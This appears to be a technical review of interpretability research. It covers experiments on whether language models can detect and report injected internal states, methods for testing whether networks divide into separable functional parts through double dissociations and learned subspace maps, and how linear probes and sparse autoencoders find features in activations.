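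Zou and colleagues found that 32 "gate heads" affected whether a model reported any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer helped select which. They gave the gate heads activations from an injection at one position and the router heads activations from an injection at another. The model usually reported the position from the router heads' activations. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their uninjected values, the model reported a position less often, even though the router heads still carried the location.

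### Is detecting an anomaly introspection?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that researchers have claimed too much. They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone could not explain, which they call privileged access. It must also come from a representation of another representation, which they call second-order computation.

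Accurate reports of internal states do not show that a system performs second-order computation. Suppose a program prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of its activation vector passes a threshold. It could detect injections reliably, and the injections would cause its reports, but nothing in the program would represent its state as its own.

Some experiments fail even the condition of privileged access. In one that Singh and colleagues re-examined, researchers labelled sentences according to where a model's activations fell along some direction, showed the model examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The task didn't require access to the activations, because a simple classifier did at least as well using only the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before the network processes them. The classifier serves as the outsider in Nisbett and Wilson's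 comparison. When Singh and colleagues chose a direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell to nearly what it would get by always giving the most common label.

Concept injection provides privileged access, because the input text stays the same. Singh and colleagues object that in Lindsey's trials "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are always true together. They added a condition that left the model's activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected injections with few false alarms, often reported these prompts as injections too. The researchers then had the models choose between "manipulated prompt", "altered activations" and "neither". Llama chose "altered activations" too often and performed near chance, while Qwen mostly chose "neither". Gemma 3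 27B also failed to distinguish the conditions.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internally caused change is introspection by Lindsey's criteria, provided that the report is grounded and internal and does not translate the change directly into words. This part of the dispute is about how much the word "introspection" should require. They also found that when they replaced a candidate with the concept's own word and injected nothing, the models seldom picked out that position, so odd text alone does not explain their results. But a different word in a list of ten is much less odd than a prompt about an obsession.

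The evidence on whether models can distinguish an injected concept from their input is mixed. In Lindsey's experiments, every Claude model performed above chance at copying out a sentence while naming a concept injected over it. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found much more confusion with images. Given a blank grey image, Gemma reported seeing the injected concept in 23 per cent of trials, and in 51 per cent when they doubled the injection strength. The rate at which it correctly reported the concept as a thought fell from 35 to 3 per cent when the image showed some other object. With a reworded prompt and no injection, Gemma claimed an injected thought for 93 per cent of pictures, typically naming an association such as "temptation" for an apple.

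This confusion matters to an analyst even if the argument is about definitions. If a model answers yes, something unusual may have happened, but the answer does not show whether the cause was in the activations or the prompt.

Singh and colleagues ask for both behavioural tests and evidence of a distinct second-order process inside the network, and cite Macar and colleagues' work as a first step. They do not conclude that models lack introspection.

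### Detecting that, without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that a model can detect a disturbance without access to its content. On their account, a model names the right concept only because the injected vector makes it more likely to write the word for that concept.

The wrong guesses are their most striking evidence. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8 per cent of those guesses were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3 per cent. If the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses would probably resemble the injected concept. Instead, they tended to be concrete, pleasant, common words.

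Three experiments also separated detection from naming:

- Putting the concept's word in the model's earlier reply raised Qwen's naming rate by up to 17.7 percentage points, but its detection rate by no more than 11.4.
- Stopping the injection before the model began to answer barely changed detection, but the model mentioned the correct concept much less often when the injection was at a middle or late layer.
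- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words at layer 35, as if the continuing injection needed time to prevail over the default guess.

Lederman and Mahowald also found that some of the yes answers had little to do with introspection. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection when the question was about another model. Even at a setting where it reported its own injections more often than another model's, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29 per cent of trials, and answered yes in 16 per cent of trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected its own injections at a higher rate than either figure, so they still conclude that some of the detection at these layers is real.

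The results for Gemma complicate the claim about naming. Gemma named the exact concept in 31.3 per cent of trials when Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked about injected thoughts, but in only 3.3 per cent when they used the same injection and asked for the first word that came to mind. If the injection merely made the word more likely, one might expect the rates to be closer. However, small changes in wording greatly affect the answers to such requests. Without any injection, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97 per cent when Lederman and Mahowald asked it to "name a word", but 2.1 per cent when they asked for the first word that came to mind.

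Detection may also begin with information about the injected concept and then lose it. Some of the evidence carriers in Gemma are specific to a subject, such as the geological features that respond to an injection of "granite", but they act on the same few gates as all the others. The gates can therefore lead the network to answer "yes" without preserving which concept was injected.

### Information that does not reach the report

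One way to avoid a bias towards "yes" is to ask the model where a concept was injected, rather than whether one was. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected a concept into one of ten sentences, and a model identified the sentence with up to 88 per cent accuracy.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, investigated how demanding this task is. They used nine sentences, so guessing gives 11.1 per cent. Alongside the model's answers, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations at the point where the model is about to answer. In OLMo 3 32B, with an injection at the first layer four times as long as a typical activation vector, they found:

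| Stage of training | Probe finds the sentence | Model names the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The location was therefore available long before the model could report it. Even the untrained network, with its random weights, carried a trace of it, since a probe trained on shuffled labels scored only 11.3 per cent there. A model could report such an obvious trace without a general ability to inspect its own computation, so success on this task is weak evidence that it could explain its reasoning.

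The results do not rule out introspection either. Rubin and colleagues trained their probe on hundreds of labelled examples, and the model may use a different signal from the one the probe detects. The released model's accuracy also fell from 89.6 to 37.7 per cent when the injection moved from layer 0 to layer 6, so a poor score at one layer does not show that a model lacks the ability.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found a more extreme version of the same gap. Ferrara altered the internals of eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked each one whether anything had changed. The models' reports distinguished real changes from sham ones with a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linear probes in two of the models detected whether a change had been made with 75 and 96 per cent accuracy. A model fine-tuned to report such changes correctly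 classified all 100 real trials and all 100 sham trials, so the test can detect accurate reports. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence was lower after real changes and distinguished them from sham ones with a score of 0.647.

Zou and colleagues succeeded with models of similar size, which seems to conflict with these failures. They tuned the layer and strength and kept the concepts that worked best, which probably explains at least part of the difference.

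### Training a model to explain itself

If the information is present and the model does not report it, training might supply the missing link. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used existing interpretability methods to produce correct answers, then fine-tuned models to give those answers in words. They trained three kinds of explanation:

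- Describing a feature. The explainer receives a direction from the target model's activations and must describe the inputs that activate it, such as "city names".
- Predicting an activation swap. The target completes "Paris is the capital of", while the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer must predict whether the answer changes, and to what.
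- Predicting the effect of a hint. The target answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint such as "Hint: B". The explainer must predict what the target would answer without it.

Li and colleagues measured the benefit of self-access by training a copy of the target and a different model on the same explanations. In the first two rows of the table, the target is Llama 3.1 8B and the different model is Qwen3 8B. The models swap roles in the other rows. Every score is out of 100, but the rows use different measures.

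| Task | Copy of the target | Different model | Copy without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe held-out features | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Describe whole activation vectors | 49.7 | 21.1 | 43.3 |
| Predict an activation swap exactly | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Predict the effect of a hint exactly | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

The copy's advantage ranges from 6 to 29 points. The untrained scores in the first two rows are inflated because they are the best of five attempts. Self-explanation also needed little data. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, the copy reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final scores on the description tasks.

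Llama 3 8B, an earlier model in the same family, did just as well, scoring 77.0 on held-out features and 49.3 on whole activation vectors. Calling this self-knowledge would therefore be misleading. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9 on held-out features, and aligning its activations with the target's raised this to 74.1. Having activations similar to the target's helps, and a copy of the target has the most similar ones.

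For the first two tasks, the explainer also receives the activations as input, so it works much like a separate model that translates activations into words. On the hint task, a copy of the target model could work out how it would answer with and without the hint. Singh and colleagues point out that simulating oneself in this way gives privileged access without second-order computation. The target model stays fixed while the explainer changes during training, so the explainer is, strictly, explaining an earlier version of itself.

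### Right answers from the wrong source

A trained report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. Suppose the greenhouse network had an extra output, trained to report the activation of neuron 2. On frost-free days that activation is the high minus the low, so the new output could calculate it from the inputs and ignore neuron 2. When the high is 20 and the low is 10, it would correctly report 10. If an experimenter then set neuron 2 to 5, a report that depended on neuron 2 would change to 5, but this one would stay at 10.

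*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this causal bypass and reports finding it in real language models. The researchers fine-tuned models to report internal quantities, such as the activation of a particular neuron. After ordinary training, the reports correlated strongly with the natural values. But when the researchers replaced a value during the computation, many of the reports did not change to match it, especially for late layers.

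Their remedy is to replace the value during training as well. They minimise

loss = w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on replaced values) + β × (drift from the original model)

where w balances the two kinds of error and β limits how much the model's ordinary behaviour changes. This largely fixed the bypass and slightly improved reports of natural values, with bigger gains on unfamiliar text such as Bengali. The skill extended to new positions in a text but not to neurons or layers missing from the training data.

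Tang and colleagues require a model to report both natural and replaced values well. A model that reports only replaced values well may be detecting anomalies. This is a reason for caution about concept injection, since even a model that always names planted concepts might be unable to report the states it enters on its own.

### Do deciding and reporting share a mechanism?

An analyst may be unable to check a report against the truth. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, propose checking instead whether the components that produce a decision also produce the report about it.

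Researchers trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character gave random numerical weights to five attributes, such as noise and price. The model could learn these weights only from examples of choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute, a question they had never trained it to answer.

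The model's choices became accurate long before its reports did. After 1,000 training steps, the preferences inferred from its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Over the same period, the learned preferences moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that this move let existing mechanisms for describing things use them.

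They then trained small add-ons to these two checkpoints, each for one new character, and selected 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only one reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each component of the add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting, and measured how similar the two patterns were. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. Contributions to reporting peaked at layer 38 in both groups, while contributions to choosing peaked at layer 38 in the accurate reporters and layer 49 in the others.

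Atkinson and colleagues supported the comparison with an intervention in which they switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover a given share of the add-on's effect.

The scores of the two groups overlap, so a low score is weak evidence about an individual model. In the main comparison, every accurate reporter came from the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one from the earlier, so some of the difference in similarity could come from the longer training itself. The criterion is appealing because nobody has to understand the report to use it, but so far it applies only to simple preferences in fine-tuned add-ons.

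### From noticing a state to describing an algorithm

None of these experiments comes close to having a model describe how it performs a task. A yes-or-no detection conveys at most one bit of information, and picking one position out of ten conveys at most about 3.3 bits. An account of how a model adds two numbers would have to state the intermediate results and explain how the model computes and combines them.

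Predicting the effects of activation swaps comes nearest to explaining a mechanism, because each correct prediction is a fact about cause and effect. But an explanation of a mechanism combines many such facts. If it needed five, and each were right 64 per cent of the time independently of the others, the whole explanation would be right only about 11 per cent of the time.

The training answers also depend on how the network has already been divided. Li and colleagues asked about features found by another tool, and about blocks of layers at particular words. If those are poor units for a network, a model trained on them will learn to give fluent descriptions in terms of the wrong parts. Self-explanation can reduce the work of an existing analysis, but it cannot show that the analysis divided the network correctly.

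For the simpler claim that a model can report a particular state, a sound test has to exclude the following explanations.

| Other explanation for a correct report | Control |
|---|---|
| The model often claims to notice something | Run enough trials without an intervention to put a tight limit on false alarms |
| The intervention makes "yes" more likely | Ask absurd questions and questions about another model, or ask where the change was |
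| The intervention makes the concept's word more likely | Repeat it with a prompt that does not mention injected thoughts |
| Any disturbance triggers the report | Use random changes that disrupt the output equally, and strange prompts with no internal change |
| The input reveals the answer | Give the input alone to a classifier or another model |
| The model infers the state from its own output | Score the first token of the answer |
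| The report follows something correlated with the state | Change the state alone, and also test natural values |

Analysts also need controls when a model fails to report an internal state. A probe can show whether the information was in the activations, and a model trained to make the report can show whether the test would have detected a success. The analyst should also try several layers, strengths and wordings before concluding that a model cannot report a state.

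## Testing whether a system divides into parts

An engineer who needs to remove one function from a system and keep another can do so only if the two are separable. The standard evidence for separability is a double dissociation, in which one ablation impairs function A but spares function B, and another impairs B but spares A. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the textbook case from neurology, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension.

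A single ablation is weak evidence that two abilities depend on separate parts. If an injury ruins a person's long division but not their counting, both may still depend on the same tissue, because division is harder and fails with less damage. That explanation becomes much less likely if another injury ruins counting but not long division.

### Why selective neurons are a poor substitute

Researchers often look instead for selective neurons, which respond during one function but not the other. This requires only recordings. But a neuron can respond to something that no later neuron uses, and a neuron that responds to everything can be essential.

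Experiments on image classifiers show that how strongly a neuron prefers one class of image is only loosely connected to how much the network's accuracy depends on it. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes work in which Morcos and colleagues measured each neuron's preference and then ablated it, finding that strong preferences did not predict large losses of accuracy. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that ablating the most selective channels of a trained classifier did less damage than ablating random ones. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity and found that networks do not need selective neurons to work properly.

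### Two signals turned by 45 degrees

A two-neuron example shows how a test of single neurons can miss a perfect division. Its geometry is that of the greenhouse network, but here the two signals are independent. Each signal, a or b, is either +1 or −1, and the neurons hold them turned by 45 degrees:

- neuron 1 = 0.71a − 0.71b
- neuron 2 = 0.71a + 0.71b
- output A = 0.71 × neuron 1 + 0.71 × neuron 2
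- output B = 0.71 × neuron 2 − 0.71 × neuron 1

Apart from rounding, output A equals a and output B equals b. Without neuron 1, both outputs become (a + b)/2. This is still correct when the signals agree, but when they disagree, both outputs are zero and the system's answers are no better than chance. The accuracy of each function therefore falls to 75 per cent. Removing neuron 2 reduces accuracy by the same amount, but the failures occur when the signals agree.

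Rotating the activations back by 45 degrees gives two coordinates, equal to a and b. Setting the first to zero and rotating forward again leaves −0.71b in neuron 1 and 0.71b in neuron 2. Output A is then zero, and output B is still exactly b.

| Removed | Output A correct | Output B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Neuron 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Neuron 2 | 75% | 75% |
| Coordinate for a | 50% | 100% |
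| Coordinate for b | 100% | 50% |

A rotation works here because the two signals have perpendicular directions. Suppose instead that a lies along (1, 0) and b along (0.6, 0.8), so that neuron 1 is a + 0.6b and neuron 2 is 0.8b. The directions are now 53 degrees apart, and a rotation keeps its axes at right angles, so no rotation can isolate both signals. A more general linear map can isolate them by using neuron 1 − 0.75 × neuron 2, which equals a, and 1.25 × neuron 2, which equals b, as the new coordinates.

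### Searching for the right coordinates

Saha and colleagues search for these cases by multiplying a layer's activations h by a matrix Q and dividing the result into a block for function A, a block for function B, and a residual for everything else. They define three levels of modularity based on how freely Q can transform h.

| Level | What Q may do | What the two functions must occupy |
|---|---|---|
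| Unit | Reorder the neurons | Different neurons |
| Orthogonal | Rotate the activations | Perpendicular subspaces |
| Linear | Rotate, stretch and shear, within a limit | Subspaces at any angle that the limit allows |

Each level includes the one above it. The limit applies to the condition number, which is the map's largest stretch divided by its smallest. A rotation has a condition number of 1, and the map for the signals 53 degrees apart has one of 2. Separating directions one degree apart would require a map with a condition number of about 115, which would greatly magnify any noise.

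For networks with known tasks, the search adjusts Q and two linear readouts together to minimise

loss = (error on task A, reading only block A) + (error on task B, reading only block B) + λ × (penalty that keeps Q within its level)

This makes each block sufficient for its own task. Nothing in the loss requires block A to be useless for task B, or requires the network to use either block, so a separate ablation test has to establish both. At every time step, the researchers apply Q, set one block to zero, convert back with the inverse of Q and let the network continue. They then measure accuracy on 500 new trials per task and compute a double dissociation index:

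DDI = max( min(own A, own B) − max(other A, other B), 0 )

Here "own A" is the drop in accuracy on task A after removing block A, and "other A" is the drop on task A after removing block B. The index uses the smaller "own" drop and the larger "other" drop, so a good result from removing one block cannot offset a poor result from removing the other.

One of their experiments shows how this works. Ten small recurrent networks (networks that feed their activations back into themselves at each step) received noisy evidence about motion and colour, with a signal that told them which to report. These are the average accuracies with the best kind of map, a linear one:

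| Removed | Motion task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the side effects are 3.6 and 2.6. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Each task has two possible answers, so guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, and even a perfect separation could score only about 0.37. Regrouping the neurons and rotating the activations both scored close to zero.

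The same networks also show that a direction can track evidence without having much effect on accuracy. For each kind of evidence, Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted its strength. These directions accounted for about 77 per cent of the variance, but removing one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### When the neurons look mixed and the subspaces do not

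The main test used recurrent networks that had learned 11 tasks, from an earlier study by Yang and colleagues. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which flattens out for large positive and negative inputs. Yang and colleagues had found clusters of specialised neurons in the softplus networks but not the tanh ones. Saha and colleagues compared pointing away from a stimulus with choosing the stronger of two stimuli, two tasks with no obvious steps in common.

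| Search | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons sorted by how they respond | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus networks were already modular by unit. In the tanh networks, removing the neurons that seemed specialised for one task harmed the other at least as much, and a search for a better grouping of neurons raised the index only to 0.08. Rotation then revealed a clear division that the score Q would have missed.

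Some pairs of tasks did not separate at any level. When the second task was the same choice between stimuli with an added delay or a cue about which stimuli to consider, the index never exceeded 0.06 in either type of network, even with the most favourable settings. Those tasks share the step of comparing two stimuli, so a good test should show that they are hard to separate.

### Weaker evidence from vision and language models

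For larger models, Saha and colleagues tested whether blocks contain the right information, not whether removing them has the right effect. In vision models, they tried to separate a picture's content from its style. They trained the map so that pictures of the same scene in different styles had similar activations in the content block, and pictures of different scenes in the same style had similar activations in the style block. They then found each test picture's nearest neighbours in each block.

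For Swin-Base, an image transformer, neighbours in the style block shared the picture's style 16.1 times as often as neighbours in the content block. The corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. With rotations the ratios were 7.2 and 2.6, and with regrouped neurons both were close to 1, meaning that style and content were not separated. Most other vision models showed the same pattern, but ResNets, an older family of image classifiers, separated the two poorly at every level. In three language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, rotations and linear maps separated grammar from meaning far better than regrouping neurons did.

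These results are weaker than those from the recurrent networks because finding information in a block does not show that the network uses it there. The motion and colour directions, for example, predicted the evidence well, but removing them had little effect. Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content block next, to check whether a model loses object recognition but can still judge texture.

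Other researchers have damaged language models directly. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports using lesions chosen by a classifier to isolate circuits for distinct language functions, such as grammatical fluency. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) gave damaged models a test battery for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Lesions to feed-forward blocks led to vague or formulaic text that drifted from the prompt, while lesions to attention produced a different set of symptoms. This difference suggests some specialisation, but it does not yet establish a double dissociation between two named functions.

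Comparing the damage to two functions also requires comparable scores. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated parts of language models one at a time to test whether this harmed comprehension and production differently. It then withdrew its index for individual parts because the result depended on the scales of the two scores. The DDI has a similar weakness because it treats a point of accuracy on one task as equal to a point on another. Accuracy on a task with two possible answers can fall only from 100 to 50 per cent before the system is guessing, while accuracy on a task with ten can fall to 10 per cent.

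### A definition based on decisions

In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) ask whether smaller components can replace a classifier without changing its decisions. Comparing accuracy is not enough to test this, because two equally accurate classifiers can still disagree on inputs near the decision boundary, where a slight change to the input would change the answer. The paper's definition therefore focuses on these inputs. The components must together agree with the original on them, must not overlap too much, and must each be substantially smaller than the original.

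Their procedure has four stages:

1. Make one component per class, which starts as a copy of the network and scores that class against its strongest rival.
2. Generate inputs near the boundary by altering an input until the answer flips, then repeatedly halving the gap between the two versions.
3. Keep the weights fixed and learn which neurons each component can do without, while preserving its answers near the boundary.
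4. Combine the components by choosing the class with the highest score, and check the result against the definition.

The table shows the results for the language model BERT-small on two tasks. In DBPedia-14, the model sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, and in AG News, it sorts news stories into four.

| Condition | Required | DBPedia-14 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement near the boundary (upper confidence limit) | at most 10% | 6.4% | 24.7% |
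| Largest overlap between two components | at most 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Neurons removed from each component | at least 30% | 50% | 50% |

Only the DBPedia-14 model met the definition. Two image classifiers, a ResNet and a vision transformer, failed because their components changed too many decisions. Removing individual weights instead of whole neurons or channels preserved more decisions, but then the components overlapped too much. According to the abstract, language transformers largely preserve their decisions when decomposed. This somewhat overstates the result, since decomposition succeeded on only one of two tasks.

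The overlap condition is also easier to meet than it looks. Overlap is the number of neurons two components share divided by the number used by at least one of them. Two components that each keep a random half of a network's neurons share about a quarter of the neurons and together cover about three-quarters, so their overlap is about 0.33. The most similar pair of DBPedia-14 components had an overlap of 0.36, so they were about as distinct as random halves. With 14 components that each keep half the neurons, the average neuron belongs to seven of them, so removing one component's neurons would probably damage others. These components are smaller networks that reproduce the original's decisions, but they are not modules that an engineer could remove one at a time.

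The failures in vision models are compatible with the separation of content from style. Lee and colleagues removed neurons, channels or individual weights without first rotating the activations. Saha and colleagues also found little separation in vision models until they allowed rotations or other linear maps. Classes might therefore still be separable after a rotation or another linear map.

### How a positive result can mislead

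The analyst has to name the functions before starting. A network might divide cleanly into parts that match no human category, and a search for grammar and meaning would miss them. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) avoids the need to name functions first by dividing the activations without labels, but someone still has to work out what each subspace does, and the divisions are too coarse, according to the paper.

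A sufficiently flexible map can also create a separation that the network does not have. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, a language model had to work out which of two people received something. Nonlinear maps perfectly matched a simple algorithm for this task to models with random weights, which could not do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. Restricting the search to linear maps therefore prevents the worst of the problem, but it also misses any nonlinear division.

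Saha and colleagues tested whether their linear maps could create a division that the network did not have. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.001 for random maps with the same amounts of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. The method also failed to separate an image's exact content from its category, which is the correct result because the content determines the category. These are good controls, but the limit on stretching was loose in places. Some of the vision maps had condition numbers around 10,000, which in the two-neuron example is enough to separate directions about a hundredth of a degree apart.

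Even a simple linear intervention can affect a network's output through a route that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with a three-neuron network and activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Ablation can mislead in the same way. Suppose neurons 1 and 3 copy the input, neuron 2 is always zero, and the output is 2 × neuron 2 + neuron 3. An input of 4 gives the activations (4, 0, 4) and an output of 4. Removing the component along (1, 1, 0) changes the activations to (2, −2, 4), and the output falls to zero. The direction therefore seems essential, but removing neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone does not change the output. The output fell because the ablation gave neuron 2 a value that it never normally has.

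To detect this, an analyst can repeat the intervention using only the part of the direction that affects later layers, here neuron 2, and check whether the activations normally vary along it. For patching, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, also recommend comparing the effect of the learned direction with that of the whole state. In one small language model, copying a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state. The effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up, so the rest of the state must have pushed the answer back by about twice the effect of copying the whole state. A large effect is therefore not evidence that a direction is a separable part. Most of the excess effect disappeared when they trained the direction to match a target effect rather than to produce a larger one.

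Separate representations at one layer do not prove separate computation. Any network that receives motion and colour through different inputs would pass a double dissociation test at its input layer, even if it combined them later. The recurrent experiments are more convincing because the ablation applies at every time step, but they do not settle whether the computation is separate. Removing the residual lowered performance on both tasks by about 15 points, which is consistent with separate streams of evidence feeding one shared decision process. Dividing the weights, rather than the activations, addresses the computation more directly.

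Neuropsychologists have found double dissociations in systems that have no module for either function. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a 1995 network by Plaut that learned to map a word's spelling to its meaning. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they relied more on the recurrent connections and less on the feed-forward ones. Damaging the feed-forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, and damaging the recurrent ones mainly impaired concrete words, although both kinds of word used both pathways.

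Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes apparent dissociations in a single-mechanism network to the two tails of a bell curve. Among 1,000 random lesions, about 23 would favour each of the two functions by more than two standard deviations. An analyst who tries many lesions and reports the best pair needs to repeat the test on new trials and compare the result with the best pair from an equally large set of random lesions.

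### What a negative result licenses

A failed search shows only that the two functions did not separate at this layer, with this family of maps, these block sizes and these inputs. The functions may share their computation, as the two versions of the choice task probably do. But they may also divide at another layer or in a nonlinear way, or the search may have missed a division that these maps could have captured. In the softplus networks, the linear maps scored 0.70 and the rotations 0.73, although every rotation is also a linear map. Either the linear search had not found the best map or there were too few test trials to measure such a small difference.

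Backup copies can also hide a function. If two groups of neurons can each do the same job, removing only one changes nothing. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites experiments in which ablating a pair of neurons often did more damage than the two separate ablations added together. It also cites evidence that a neuron with little effect on overall accuracy can matter a lot for one class. The analyst should therefore try removing groups and score each function separately. The analyst should also check the raw drops in accuracy, because a DDI of zero can mean either that neither function was affected or that both failed together.

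When a search finds no division in a network, running it on a network with a known division shows whether it could have found one. One can take a network that is modular by unit, such as a softplus network, apply a random rotation to its activations, and run the same search on the result. If the search does not recover the known division, its failure on the other network means little. If it does, that failure gives the analyst reason to stop assigning the two functions to separate linear subspaces at the layer searched, and to expect that a linear edit there to one function will affect the other.

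## Finding parts in the activations

When analysts can't name a network's functions in advance, they first have to learn what it represents, usually by looking for meaningful directions in its activations. The least demanding method checks for one chosen property at a time. More demanding methods identify candidate features without analysts choosing them first, trace how features affect one another, or use a second language model to describe activations in words.

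### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of a layer's activations reveals a chosen property. To check whether a language model represents the fact that a text is in French, an analyst runs the model on French and other texts, records the activations at one layer, and labels each recording 1 or 0. The probe estimates the probability that the text is French:

p = S(w · h + b)

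Here h is the list of activations, w holds one learned weight per neuron, b is a learned constant, and S maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Gradient descent adjusts w and b until p is high for French texts and low for the others, while the network stays fixed. The analyst then measures the probe's accuracy on new texts.

Probes work well on mixed neurons. In the greenhouse network, neuron 1 computes H + L and neuron 2 computes H − L, so neither neuron alone shows whether the day's high was above 20. A probe with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −20 computes H − 20, which is positive only when the high was above 20. For a high of 25 and a low of 5, the activations are 30 and 20 and the probe's output is 5. For a high of 18 and a low of 12, the activations are 30 and 6 and the output is −2.

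A probe can also succeed on information that the network never uses. Suppose the greenhouse network had a third neuron that copied the high but had weights of zero to both outputs. A probe could read the high from it perfectly, yet removing the neuron would not change either output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case, in which an activation has no further effect because later weights read only directions at right angles to it.

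As with the motion and colour directions in the recurrent networks, only an intervention can show whether the network uses what a probe finds.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the properties for which someone has prepared labels. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few ingredients at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

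- z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
- x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec
- loss = average of ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ )

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the list of activations from one layer of the network under study.
- W_enc and b_enc are the encoder's weights and constants, which turn x into z.
- z is a list of values called latents, often 16 to 64 times as long as x.
- W_dec and b_dec are the decoder's weights and constants, which turn z into x̂, an approximation of x. Each column of W_dec is a direction that the analyst treats as a candidate feature, and together these directions form the dictionary.
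- ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared error of the reconstruction.
- ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents, none of which is negative.
- λ sets the price of using latents.

This penalty lets the method recover overlapping features. Consider the three features that share two neurons at 120 degrees to one another. If only the second is present, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). In this example, λ is 0.1 and every dictionary direction has length 1. The table compares a dictionary of the three true features with one that has separate directions for the positive and negative values of each neuron.

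| Dictionary | Latents in use | Squared error | Price of latents | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True features | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.095 | 0.098 |
| Neuron axes | 0.45 and 0.82 | 0.005 | 0.127 | 0.132 |

Both dictionaries could rebuild the activations exactly, so reconstruction error alone cannot distinguish them. The true features give a lower total loss because they need only one active latent. An encoder finds that latent by taking the inner product of the activations with each direction, which gives −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and subtracting 0.05. ReLU then leaves 0, 0.95 and 0. The latent is slightly below 1 because shrinking it a little reduces the sparsity penalty by more than it increases the error.

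The recovery depends on features rarely occurring together. When the first two features are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the same encoder gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0, so the reconstruction is less than half as long as it should be. A larger dictionary could add a direction for this pair, which would reduce the loss even though the pair is not itself a feature.

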